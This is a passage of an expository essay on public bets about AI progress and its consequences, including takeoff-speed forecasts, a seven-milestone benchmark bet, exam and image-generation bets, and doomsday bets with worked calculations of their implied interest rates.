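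Even the effect on timelines was arguable. A month after the contest, a forecaster writing in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028, because the unusually fast progress he had thought quite plausible for 2025 hadn't happened. He saw a reasonable case for raising the probability of automation by 2033, since the steady trend now looked more reliable, but he didn't think it outweighed the evidence for later automation. He now thought automation before 2028 would most likely require a breakthrough that broke the trend.

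His reasoning separates the two questions well. Evidence that progress is steady can make very early dates less likely and somewhat later ones more likely. Such evidence would make someone who had expected a sudden jump less confident, whatever they thought of the medal.

People may have confused timelines with takeoff because of the two men's own views. One commenter on Christiano's post admitted losing track of the disagreement behind the bet, and thought people connected long timelines with smooth takeoff because Christiano seemed to believe in both. Writers also define the terms very differently, which is part of why Larsen, in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, lists "fast" and "slow" takeoff among the concepts he would like people to rely on less.

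The medal bears on takeoff indirectly, through when people expect AI far beyond human level to arrive. If it arrives soon, there may not be time for the four-year doubling of world output that Christiano's definition of a gradual takeoff requires. Evidence for an early arrival is therefore also some evidence for a takeoff that Christiano would call fast, even if every measure of AI ability rises smoothly until then. But in 2025 the medal did not bring most people's expected arrival dates forward by much, so for them it was only weak evidence of a fast takeoff.

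### The pace since the medal

Better evidence on the pace of progress has come since. The research group METR records how long skilled people take on software tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time, called its 50 per cent time horizon. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since the start of 2024.

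Progress had therefore sped up, though by how much is uncertain. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which cut the values for recent models by up to a fifth. Later estimates of the doubling time are longer than 89 days. *Q1 2026 timelines update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) puts it at four to four and a half months.

The measurements become unreliable for the most capable models, where they would be most useful. METR could establish only that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it tested in early 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, because METR's tasks are too short to measure anything longer. If the trend turned sharply upward after that, METR's chart wouldn't show it until somebody built longer tasks, which are expensive because skilled people have to spend days on each one to establish how long it takes. The horizon also covers only software work, and a model that succeeds at a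 task half the time still can't do the job alone.

A shorter doubling time doesn't settle the argument between Christiano and Yudkowsky, because both men's views allow for it. Smooth progress so far doesn't settle it either. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso says that progress has been "extremely smooth", and takes this as a reason to think that people can learn from failures as they go. The article reports that Yudkowsky still fears there won't be time for this before AGI. Smooth progress should slightly lower one's estimate of the probability of a sudden leap, as Shulman argued in 2021, but it is also consistent with Yudkowsky's theory.

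Revenue growth fits Christiano's view somewhat better, and AI is no longer the tiny industry it was when he and Yudkowsky debated. According to *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026), OpenAI's revenue grew by 200 to 300 per cent in 2025 and Anthropic's by around 800 per cent. Anthropic then tripled its revenue in one quarter of 2026, a pace that would multiply it by about 80 in a year. Yudkowsky had doubted that weaker AI would enter the economy easily, and at least in software it has. But these are the revenues of a few companies, and world output is still far from doubling in four years. By November 2026, Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) was partly about why revenue growth was slowing even though METR had reported that AI progress had doubled.

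### What would decide the question

The disagreement about takeoff depends largely on what happens once AI systems do AI research themselves. Christiano (2026) writes in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that when AI does all the research, better AI means more and better researchers, who then improve it further. He thinks the evidence, though very uncertain, suggests that this may be enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. If so, the six months after full automation could bring more algorithmic progress than the years since the transformer appeared.

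Suppose that AI systems do all the research, that their research speed doubles whenever the software gets twice as good, and that the first such doubling takes six months. Later improvements are harder to find, so each doubling needs more research than the last. Progress speeds up if each needs less than twice as much, and slows down if each needs more than twice as much. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes 6 × 1.5/2 = 4.5 months and the third about 3.4. The total never exceeds 24 months, so on paper the software improves without limit within two years. If each doubling needs 2.5 times as much, the second takes 7.5 months and the third 9.4.

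This is the same kind of threshold as in Yudkowsky's example of the nuclear pile. It is harder to locate in real research, which also needs computers for experiments, and these don't multiply just because the software gets better. An Olympiad medal gives almost no information about which side of the threshold AI research is on. The medal shows that AI can solve hard problems that people have already solved, but the threshold depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

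Mathematics has given Christiano a different reason to worry. In a Toronto lecture in November 2026, reported in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he said that AI progress had sped up over the past year. He argued that AI had produced more advances in mathematics in October than the previous decade had, and asked what would happen if the same thing occurred in machine learning. He granted that machine learning is messier and more limited by computing power, but it also attracts far more money and attention. This is a much stronger analogy than the Olympiad because it concerns new results rather than exam problems, though it still assumes that machine learning research would respond as mathematics did.

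Christiano himself now expects powerful AI much sooner than he used to. In September 2026, he thought full automation of AI research could easily take from several months to several years. In November, he told Patel that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything, within a year if developers didn't slow down.

He hasn't said there how this fits his old definition. If superintelligence arrived in late 2027 and world output doubled in the following year, that would fairly clearly be a fast takeoff by the standard in *Takeoff Speeds*, because at recent growth rates output could not have doubled over any earlier four-year period. In 2021 he gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three overall, and his forecast for a single year, assuming no slowdown, is now about as high. The world economy might take years to respond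 even to superintelligence, in which case the takeoff could still count as gradual. In the September statement, he attributes his concern to the recent trajectory of AI capabilities and the continued difficulty of alignment, and he doesn't mention the Olympiad.

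## Bets on lists of AI milestones

A slightly different set of problems at the 2025 Olympiad could have changed who won the bet. A milestone bet is on how many AI achievements from a list will occur by a set date, so it depends less on any single event. A bet on Cotra's basket of 20 benchmarks would have been an example.

Each item on such a list is a proxy, a measurable event that the bettors use in place of the claim in dispute. An AI could pass an item while the claim is false, for example by doing well on school exams when hardly any jobs have changed. The claim could also be true while an item stays unmet, for example if an AI can run a company over the internet but no robot can fold a shirt. These errors average out across a list only if they differ from item to item. If every item is easier than it looks, adding more items does not correct the error.

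### The offer of April 2022

In spring 2022, a writer on LessWrong estimated a more than 30 per cent chance that AI would become extremely dangerous in three to seven years. The writer urged leaders of effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work, to sound the alarm. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, two researchers who study trends in AI, thought the claim was much too strong and worried that those leaders would act hastily. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022), they offered to bet up to $1,000 against the claim.

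They listed seven milestones and bet that no more than one would occur. People could take the bet with a deadline of 1 January 2026 at even odds, or 1 January 2030 at 3 to 1 in the pair's favour.

| Milestone | What had to happen |
|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | An AI scores above 80% in every subject |
| Size of a training run | A laboratory spends more than 10³⁰ operations, or $1 billion at cloud prices, on training one model |
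| MATH, a set of competition problems | An AI scores above 90% without a calculator |
| APPS, a set of programming problems | An AI solves more than 80% of the competition-level problems with its first answer, passing every test case |
| Mathematical Olympiad | An AI wins gold on Christiano's criteria |
| Housework | A robot washes dishes, unloads an ordinary dishwasher and fills a cabinet, breaking nothing and taking less than 120% of a person's time |
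| Driving | Tesla's self-driving system makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles |

The pair wrote unusually detailed resolution criteria. To price a training run, they would take the lowest rate among Google, Microsoft and Amazon and adjust it for inflation. A video of the robot would count only if viewers could work out its failure rate and its speed over at least ten dishes. If the two sides disagreed about the robot, the pair would email the first author of the work. Test results would not count if the AI had seen the questions in training.

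Two people accepted. Tomás B. took the 2026 version, with $500 on each side, and Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 version, betting $1,500 against the proposers' $500. A few others said they would accept but never finalised a bet.

Small probabilities add up when a bet counts seven items. If the items are independent and each has a 20 per cent chance of occurring by 2026, the chance of at most one is 0.8⁷ + 7 × 0.2 × 0.8⁶, or about 58 per cent, and the pair should expect to win. At 25 per cent each, the chance falls to 44 per cent, so the pair would be more likely to lose than win even though each item was unlikely. However, MMLU, MATH and APPS all test language models, so they would tend to be met together. If they always were, the 44 per cent would rise to 55, because whenever one of the three was unmet, the other two would be as well.

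### Objections to the terms

Several commenters said the odds didn't contradict the post. Taking the 2030 version means staking $3 to win $1, which makes sense only for someone who puts the chance of two or more milestones above 75 per cent. The 2026 version requires more than 50 per cent. A person could give dangerous AI a 30 per cent chance, as the post did, and consistently refuse both bets. Barnett replied that the milestones fall well short of AGI, so the post's author should think them far more likely than 30 per cent. That is true, but it doesn't show that the author should put them above 75 per cent, and one critic who roughly agreed with the post wouldn't have taken the bet.

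One commenter thought that Barnett and Besiroglu's even odds on milestones like these by 2026 already amounted to a forecast of short timelines. Barnett said in the comments on their offer that he expected to lose the 2030 bet but had made it because the odds were good enough. At 3 to 1, he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even.

Another commenter complained about locking up money for eight years for a 33 per cent return. If Helm-Burger set aside $1,500 in April 2022 and won $500 in January 2030, he would earn about 3.8 per cent a year, less than people usually expect from an index fund. The terms didn't mention a deposit, so he could have invested the money in the meantime. But someone who expects AI to drastically change the world by 2030 has reason to value money less in 2030 than now. The pair offered to replace the long bet with a series of two-year contracts, and some readers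 suggested paying the pessimist first, as in bets on the end of the world.

The small number of takers is weak evidence about what people believed. Barnett later said he was surprised that so few accepted, since anyone who knew the benchmarks could have seen that his predictions were poor. A reader wondered whether people who talked about short timelines believed in them. Barnett thought it more likely that few people had noticed how weak the benchmarks were. With $500 at stake, they had little reason to check.

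People also disagreed about the robot and car milestones. Barnett said he would be baffled if AGI could be imminent while AI still couldn't drive well, wash dishes or solve word problems in mathematics. The post's author answered that the danger would come from an AI that was extremely good at writing software but might understand the physical world little better than existing systems did. On this view, which is close to Yudkowsky's, the robot and car items might not occur before a takeoff, so the taker would need two of the other five items on the list of seven.

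Barnett had chosen mostly benchmarks because he considered them neutral. He expected believers in a fast takeoff to think that AI will do well on tests before AGI arrives, even if it has almost no economic effect until then. Believers in a gradual takeoff also expect good scores. This made the bet acceptable to both sides, but it also means that the result isn't evidence for one view over the other.

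### How the pair lost

In June 2022, Google announced Minerva, a language model specialised in mathematics, which scored about 50 per cent on MATH, up from a previous best of 6.9 per cent. Barnett then gave himself a 50 per cent chance of winning the 2026 bet and a 25 per cent chance of winning the 2030 bet, the break-even probabilities for the two bets.

Barnett then downloaded the problems for the first time. Before making the offer, he had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as a set of difficult competition questions. Many were simple calculations, some of them easy enough for Wolfram Alpha, an online calculator. He also learned that the 6.9 per cent had come from a version of GPT-2, an old and fairly small model, because nobody had trained a larger one for the test. He concluded that MATH was easier than he had thought, and moved his median date for AGI forward by only a few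 years. Someone who had taken the other side of the bet replied that existing models had still been capable of more than anyone realised, and offered a second bet with a harder item in place of MATH. Barnett declined, saying he had been too careless the first time.

Other forecasters had also misjudged MATH. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley researcher who helped create the benchmark and was Alex Wei's doctoral adviser, ran a contest in 2021 in which professional forecasters predicted the best MATH score over the next four years. They expected about 13 per cent by the end of June 2022 and a little over 50 per cent by mid-2025. Steinhardt was surprised by how optimistic they were, but Minerva reached their 2025 figure three years early. Unlike Barnett, these forecasters had every reason to study the benchmark, and their predictions were still much too low.

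Some months later, Barnett wrote a retrospective and found poor reasoning behind almost every item. MMLU scores were rising fast enough to pass 90 per cent within a few years. He had also thought guessing would score 20 per cent, but the questions have four options, so guessing scores 25. A commenter replied that 80 per cent is still hard for a person, since ordinary people score about 35 and experts about 90. That is fair, but the bet depended on how fast models were approaching 80 per cent.

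He noted that the computing power used to train the largest models was doubling every six months. Another three and a half years at that rate would multiply it by 2⁷, or 128. If prices stayed the same, a run costing $8 million would become one costing $1 billion. If the price of computing fell by 30 per cent a year, the rate in the pair's terms, the starting run would have to cost about $27 million to reach $1 billion. The other condition, 10³⁰ operations, was always unlikely to be met, because the starting run would have needed thousands of times more computing than any known model had used. Tamay Besiroglu had himself helped to measure the doubling time, in a 2022 paper that put it at five to six months.

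On these two items, the pair could have seen the problem by extending a published trend line. Barnett wrote in a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* that past trends pointed to a loss unless progress slowed a lot. Sceptics of AI often respect ordinary trends, as Christiano did, but these sceptics of short timelines lost because they hadn't extrapolated the trend, which favoured the other side.

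The remaining items had other faults:

- Barnett now estimated that about 80 per cent of the MATH problems needed no real mathematical insight, so 90 per cent required only basic competence at the rest.
- On APPS, he had missed a finding in DeepMind's paper on its programming system AlphaCode, that a program could pass all the test cases without being correct.
- For the Olympiad he had relied on Christiano, who had overestimated how hard a gold medal is.
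- He had wanted the Tesla item to mean roughly human-level driving, but had not worked out what that was in numbers. Most drivers cover well over 100,000 miles in their lives.
- He still thought they had been right about the robot.

MATH is a poor example of the lesson about trends. Extrapolating from a GPT-2 score would have produced a forecast that was much too low, as it probably did for Steinhardt's forecasters. Taking an inside view by looking at the problems would have helped more.

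### Two early concessions

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. It averaged 86.4 per cent on MMLU, and readers began to say that Barnett had lost. He pointed out that a model could average 86 without scoring above 80 in each of the 57 subjects. Another reader cited the British government's plan to spend £900 million on a supercomputer. Barnett answered that the $1 billion had to be spent on a single training run, so a machine that trained many models wouldn't count.

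He was right on both points, but he conceded on 16 March 2023, the same week. He didn't look forward to years of people claiming victory early, and thought that if he won, it would probably be on a technicality. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December. Both paid, although one of the winners offered to return the money if the world turned out better than expected.

Barnett conceded nearly three years before the first deadline and nearly seven before the second, when none of the seven milestones had clearly occurred. His concession was therefore a forecast that he would lose, and it was a good one.

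### The seven milestones in January 2026

At least two milestones occurred by 1 January 2026, so the pair would have lost anyway. AI models won Olympiad gold in July 2025 under Christiano's criteria, which the pair had adopted. By that month, Wei was listing MATH among the tests that language models had mastered. Manifold's traders had already cut the pair's chances to 8 per cent by February 2025.

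It is harder to be sure about MMLU and APPS, because companies usually publish an average for MMLU and have mostly moved on to harder programming tests. Barnett had commented on the market that a strange event, such as people no longer publishing results on his benchmarks, might save him from losing. A reader who returned to the argument about three years later thought the benchmark and mathematics milestones had all been met. Nobody seems to have credibly estimated any training run at close to 10³⁰ operations. It is less clear whether a run had cost $1 billion at cloud prices by the end of 2025, since laboratories rarely disclose what a single run costs.

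The same reader noted that the two items set in the physical world had not been met. No public result seems to have met either of them since, and both are hard to prove. A short film of a robot putting away plates is not enough without failure rates, since the robot must make errors on fewer than 1 per cent of full attempts without knowing beforehand where the dishes are. One commenter imagined the opposite problem, a huge machine of vibrating trays and rubber cones that could put away any dish with almost no intelligence.

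To meet the self-driving item, Tesla itself would have to publish the rate of major mistakes, including those that a human driver prevented. Crashes per mile with a driver at the wheel wouldn't be enough, because the driver may have prevented many crashes. A commenter asked to include other companies, such as Waymo. As written, the item would remain unmet even if a competitor solved self-driving completely.

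So far, AI has passed the tests that take place on a computer but not the two physical ones, the robot and the car. The post predicted something close to this when explaining why those two were poor warnings.

### What the loss should have changed

The bet failed to disprove the short-timelines hypothesis, but that is not enough reason to accept it and expect dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029, as one commenter thought Barnett should. Suppose that two or more milestones had a 90 per cent chance of occurring by 2026 if the hypothesis was true and a 50 per cent chance if it was false. The likelihood ratio is then 1.8, so someone who gave the hypothesis a 30 per cent chance should raise that to about 44 per cent.

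Barnett replied that the answer depends on what people mean by AGI. If it means scoring very highly on college exams, his median date had moved from about 2030 to 2025 over two years. If it means radically transforming the human condition, his median had moved from about 2070 to 2047, because regulation, war or other setbacks could delay the change. In *Updating my AI timelines*, from December 2022, he said AI could be general and dangerous well before it made the world economy grow by more than 30 per cent a year. He would weakly bet on such growth arriving before 2039, assuming no coordinated delays or unrelated catastrophes and that his basic approach was right.

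His distinction between passing tests and changing the economy is a good one, and he made it soon after the offer, before he was losing. He said AI had been doing well on benchmarks since 2012, and each time people had written a harder one. But the distinction also weakens his bet. If benchmark scores are such a weak guide to how close a transformation is, winning would have been poor evidence against the alarm he was trying to calm.

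### Olympiad gold for $500

The $500 bet with Michael Vassar, made at even odds, has the same gap between a proxy and a claim. Its proposer would win if an AI earned gold at the latest Olympiad before 2026, whether or not the AI was released. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed to judge any dispute. After an AI earned silver in July 2024, the proposer thought he was very likely to win, and the gold medals a year later met the terms.

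He had bet because he thought that once AI could beat humans at mathematics, humans would no longer be better at any fundamental ability. One commenter compared problems by how long people take to solve them. If a school problem counts as 1, an Olympiad problem counts as about 100, a typical research problem as 10,000, and research that could transform the world as 100,000, so Olympiad gold covers two of the five factors of ten. The proposer agreed that AI would still have further to go after winning gold, but he considered the medal a better sign that superintelligence would arrive soon than some of his readers did.

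### Caplan's exams

Barnett has also bet as an optimist about AI. In January 2023, ChatGPT scored 31 out of 100, a D, on a labour economics midterm set by Bryan Caplan, who was unimpressed. Caplan's reaction surprised Barnett, because ten years earlier no program could have written a coherent answer to an economics question. He challenged Caplan to a bet.

*AI Bet!* (Caplan, 2023) sets out the terms of Caplan's bet with Barnett. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses, once each, and grade it as he grades his students. If it gets an A or A- on at least five, he owes Barnett $500. If not, Barnett owes him $500, which Barnett paid in advance in January 2023. Barnett can appeal to the economist Alex Tabarrok, who may throw out an unfair exam and replace it with Caplan's next most recent one. If Tabarrok throws out more than four exams,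 the bet is off and Barnett gets his money back.

Caplan took an outside view. He argued that at least 95 per cent of new technologies are greatly oversold, and he counted AI among them. A reader pointed out that anyone who follows this rule will be right 95 per cent of the time and will miss every technology that matters. Caplan could have used the record of language models over the previous ten years, which was a more specific reference class than technologies in general.

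Two months later, GPT-4 took the same exam and Caplan gave it 73, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett graded a separate attempt as strictly as he could and gave it 66. Both scores were As, which start at 60. Caplan wouldn't have been surprised by a C that year, a B in three years and a mixture of As and Bs by 2029. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, he admitted that relying on base rates had misled him. He suspected at first that the model had learned the answers from his blog, though friends who knew the subject assured him it hadn't. To test this, he gave it an exam for a new course, and *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that it got the highest score.

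Caplan still didn't concede, because he thought he had a 10 to 15 per cent chance of winning by luck and inflation was reducing the real value of what he would have to repay. He doesn't seem to have conceded since, so the bet remains open until 2029. In early 2025, Manifold's traders gave him a 7 per cent chance. Unlike Barnett, who paid up on a bet he could still have won on a technicality, Caplan already holds the money and loses nothing by waiting.

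An exam is also a proxy, and the score depends heavily on who writes it. *GPT-4 Fails Economics* reports that the same model scored 4 out of 90 on questions from a second-year course at the University of Rochester. Caplan's exam partly rewarded knowing what well-known economists had argued, and GPT-4 got full marks on two such questions. It got only 3 out of 10 on a question that required using supply and demand to work out how licensing affects mechanics' wages.

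### Alexander's pictures

In June 2022, Scott Alexander bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that image generators would soon learn to follow complicated instructions. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw all the objects in a request but combined them in whatever way looked most natural. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix problems like this. Vitor thought they arose because these systems lacked an internal model of the world.

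They agreed on five prompts, including the fox, a llama with a bell on its tail, and a stained glass picture of a woman with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. On 1 June 2025, the best available model would make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one image was right in every detail. Gwern would decide any dispute.

People tested the prompts several times before the deadline, and their counts often differed:

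| Date | Model | Prompts passed, most generous count | Prompts passed, strictest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | 0 |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 3 | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | 2 |
| December 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | 4 | 3 |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 | 5 |

In September 2022, Alexander claimed victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, based on his own generous count. Imagen wouldn't draw people, so he had to ask for robots instead. Readers protested that the basketball was more orange than red and that the farmer barely looked like a farmer. Edwin Chen, who runs the data-labelling company Surge AI, had his staff check the images. They accepted only the image of the cat in a top hat, and Alexander agreed to wait.

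Forecasters expected the wait to be short. The community forecast on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) reached 90 per cent, but Chen found in January 2024 that the images still lacked the raven's key and the llama's bell. His ruling infuriated traders on other sites, who had been forecasting how strictly he would judge as well as how the technology would develop, and had apparently underestimated his strictness.

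In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander reports that ChatGPT 4o got all five prompts right on the first attempt, and that Gwern agreed he had won. Alexander thought the judges had been right to reject the earlier models, which got some prompts right partly by accident. He won comfortably, but he had originally guessed that progress would take a few months, and it took about two and a half years even on the most generous reading of the later tests.

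Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, responded at once with *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*. It accepted that Alexander had won on the bet's specific terms, but disputed that AI had therefore mastered compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts. Five prompts are a small sample, and they had been public for three years. Alexander himself reported some evidence for Marcus's view. He asked 4o for a fox in lipstick with a red basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a particular headline and a raven holding a key, and the model couldn't get it quite right. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once. He expects the problem to go away when models can draw a picture in stages and check it against the request, and has offered to bet on that.

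## Bets on the end of the world by a set date

Barnett and Caplan could expect to collect if they won their bets on benchmarks and exams, but the winner of a bet on human extinction can't collect, because nobody will be left to pay. In a doomsday bet, the sceptic therefore pays at the start, so the pessimist can spend the money before the predicted end. If humanity still exists on the agreed date, the pessimist repays the money with a premium.

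The economist Garett Jones described such a contract on Econlib in 2012. He called it an "uninsurance policy" because the pessimist collects first and pays out only if nothing goes wrong. In his example, someone who expects American government bonds to be worthless in 12 years takes $1 today and pays back $2 if the bonds hold their value. Jones thought $4 might be fairer if the pessimist had no collateral.

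Yudkowsky had proposed a version of this in 2007. Suppose one person thinks gold will become worthless in 2020 and another thinks it will take until 2030. The second pays the first an ounce of gold a year until 2020, and then receives two ounces a year until 2030. Yudkowsky hoped that a market in such contracts would show when people expected the end. Robin Hanson answered that the market would only reproduce interest rates, which already combine people's impatience with their doubts about whether anyone will have to keep a promise to repay. Yudkowsky later accepted the objection, which also applies to the bets made since.

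### The terms

In January 2017, Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that isn't aligned with human values hasn't ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan published the full terms, which Yudkowsky wrote. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the surface of the Earth. He also wins if somebody who controls an AI uses it to end the world on purpose. Yudkowsky wins if somebody builds an AI and releases it without controlling it, and it ends the world. The debt passes to Yudkowsky's main heir if the heir inherits more than $200 from him.

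Caplan said he would have offered the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, since he couldn't collect in any of those cases either.

The largest of these bets is between Vasco Grilo, a donor who had come to prefer animal welfare to AI safety, and Greg Colbourn, who thought AGI was at most five years away and about 90 per cent likely to lead to doom. Grilo (2024) reported that June, in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, that he had sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must send €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, to Grilo or an organisation he chooses. The money is due in January 2028, and Grilo's current choice is The Humane League, an animal charity.

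Caplan announced a second bet in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), with Colbourn, whose name he spells Colburn. He has paid Colbourn $250, and Colbourn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030. Caplan remarked that nobody else had tried to make the same bet with him since 2017, despite Yudkowsky's many followers.

Colbourn and another donor also made an arrangement that they wrote as a pair of gifts rather than a bet, in the hope that a court would be more likely to enforce it. In 2025, the other donor gave $5,000 to PauseAI's American organisation, and Colbourn promised $7,500 in return, adjusted for inflation, in two instalments. Each is due only if more than a billion biological humans are alive on the date. The first fell due in July 2026, and the second falls due in January 2028.

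Caplan's two bets and Grilo's are still open. Colbourn has offered to bet as much as $250,000. Several readers of Grilo's post offered to bet against him, one for six figures, but none seems to have offered to bet on his side. Many people are willing to bet that the world will survive, but Colbourn seems to be almost the only one willing to bet substantial sums that it won't.

### What the price implies

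If a bet doubles the sceptic's money should the world survive, a pessimist may do well to accept it even if he puts the chance of doom somewhat below 50 per cent, because he has the use of the sceptic's money for years.

If the real interest rate, the rate after inflation is subtracted, is 2 per cent a year, Yudkowsky would need to set aside 200/1.02¹³, or about $155, today to be sure of having $200 in 13 years. He needs the money only if the world survives, so if he puts the probability of doom at p, the bet costs him $155 × (1 − p) on average. He receives $100 for it, so he gains if p is more than 1 − 100/155, or about 35 per cent.

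For any bet that doubles the money over n years at a real interest rate of r, the pessimist gains if the chance of doom is more than 1 − (1 + r)ⁿ/2. The table applies this to the three bets, and also gives the real interest rate that the pessimist is in effect paying:

| Bet | Length | Real interest the pessimist pays | Break-even chance of doom at 2% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | 13 years | 5.5% a year | 35% | 6% |
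| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | 3.7 years | 21% a year | 46% | 40% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | Under 4 years | About 20% a year | 46% | 40% |

The break-even chance of doom in the 2017 bet depends heavily on the interest rate. At 5.5 per cent, $100 doubles in the 13 years to 2030, so the break-even chance is about zero. When Caplan announced the bet, he said he was mainly betting that real interest rates would stay below 5.5 per cent. He thought rates were far more likely to reach that level than humanity was to end.

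LessWrong's *Bets registry* lists a more extreme bet between Yudkowsky and a user called MixedNuts. One paid the other $100 in 2012 and is owed $200, adjusted for inflation, in 2112 if the Earth still exists in its current form and most people have not been uploaded to computers. Doubling the money in a century takes a return of 0.7 per cent a year after inflation. At 2 per cent, $100 would grow to more than $700, so whoever took the $100 made a good deal even if certain that the Earth would be fine.

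The sceptic makes a similar calculation to the pessimist's. Grilo assumed that his money would otherwise have earned 5 per cent a year, the average real return on global stocks since 1900. Over the length of his bet, €10,000 would then have grown to about €12,000. For the bet to match that, he needed a 60 per cent chance of getting €20,000, and he thought the chance was about 90 per cent. Since he puts the yearly risk of human extinction at one in ten million, almost all of the other 10 per cent was doubt that he would be paid.

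Yudkowsky warned readers against inferring from the bet that he put the chance of doom by 2030 above 35 per cent. He had lost two large bets in 2016, while Caplan had won all of his, and he said he wanted to exploit Caplan's luck by getting him to bet on the world's survival. He wrote that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance", though he added that people might draw conclusions from his having felt that survival until 2030 was the most he could reasonably ask for. One commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky plainly wants to lose, which makes it even harder to infer his beliefs from the bet.

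Tying the repayment to an investment would remove the guesswork about interest rates and make the odds much easier to read. Robin Hanson and Joshua Fox did this in *Bets on an Extreme Future*, where they disagreed about whether the first AIs to control most computing power would be copies of human brains. The loser owes whatever $3,000 invested in a fund tracking large American companies is worth when the bet is settled. If a sceptic handed over one share of such a fund and the pessimist promised two back, the break-even chance of doom would be 50 per cent whatever the market did. If the pessimist promised 1.1 shares, it would be 9 per cent. This arrangement suits someone who would otherwise have kept the money in the fund.

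### "Just a loan"

Scott Sumner, another economist, asked in a comment on Caplan's announcement how the bet differed from any other loan. He pointed out that if the world ended, he wouldn't have to pay back his mortgage either. He thought the bet made sense as a way for two well-known intellectuals to go on record, but that without the public debate it was "really just a loan".

He was right about the money, which makes it hard to infer a pessimist's beliefs from the bet. Suppose Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000 at a real rate of 10 per cent, with nothing to pay until January 2028. If the world survives, he would owe the bank about €14,200, whereas he owes Grilo €20,000. If the world ends, he owes nothing in either case. The loan is better if the world survives and just as good if it ends, so he should prefer it whether he puts the chance of doom at 1 per cent or 99 per cent. The same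 is true at any real rate below 21 per cent, or below 5.5 per cent for the 2017 bet.

An ordinary bank loan might have met even that lower limit. At 6 per cent compound interest, a $100 loan would grow to $213 in 13 years. That is more than the $200 Yudkowsky owes, but his debt rises with prices. With inflation of 2 per cent a year, he will owe about $259.

A commenter on *Betting on bad futures* concluded that people should bet on the world's end by borrowing money and against it by lending it. One reader of Grilo's post told Colbourn that he could have borrowed the €10,000 elsewhere, given it to PauseAI and paid back about €15,000. Another said that no beliefs could make the bet rational for Colbourn.

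Grilo answered that a person who can gain from the bet should first borrow from banks until further loans become as expensive as the bet, and then do both. This is correct but concedes most of the objection. Lenders charge more, or refuse to lend, as a borrower's debts grow, so a bet at 21 per cent may eventually be the cheapest way left to borrow. Someone who hasn't reached that stage has no financial reason to take the bet.

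Colbourn said he was already there. He has no stable income, so banks won't lend to him. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10 per cent, but the rate might go above 15 during the bet, and he would have to trust the lending platform with his collateral. Even at 15 per cent, he would owe only about €16,700 on a €10,000 loan by January 2028. Borrowing still looks cheaper than the bet, though Grilo asked for no collateral and the platform would.

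He also expected his investments in start-ups and cryptocurrency to more than double by 2028 if the world survived. That expectation alone would justify borrowing at 21 per cent, whatever he thought about extinction. A critic in the comments had made the same point, that such a bet can be on high returns to capital rather than on doom.

Colbourn bet mainly for reasons other than profit. He thought a given sum would do much more for PauseAI in 2024 than twice as much would in 2028. He also wanted to show that he was serious, and said he would have preferred to bet against somebody who dismissed the danger altogether. One commenter thought it slightly bad for people to present a financially losing bet as a statement of belief when they hoped to make up the loss in publicity. Colbourn was open about his motive, so he misled nobody, but terms accepted for the sake of publicity are weak evidence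 of his probabilities.

### Would a sincere pessimist borrow?

When he announced his bet with Colbourn, Caplan said he had never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy his final years. He argued that pessimists obviously would if they took their own view seriously. Tyler Cowen has made a similar challenge about financial markets. *Betting on AI risk* gives the two usual answers: believers did act, by buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and markets can't price an event like this. The share purchases are evidence that believers expected AI to become important, but the shares would be no help if the world ended.

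Caplan's argument works well against a person who is nearly certain of doom by a known date and can find a lender, but few pessimists are in that position. Colbourn gave himself about a 50 per cent chance of never having to pay Grilo back. Suppose someone with the same opinion earns €50,000 a year and borrows €100,000 for four years at 10 per cent. He can spend an extra €25,000 a year, but he also has an even chance of surviving and owing €146,000, nearly three years' income. Turning down that loan is consistent with his opinion.

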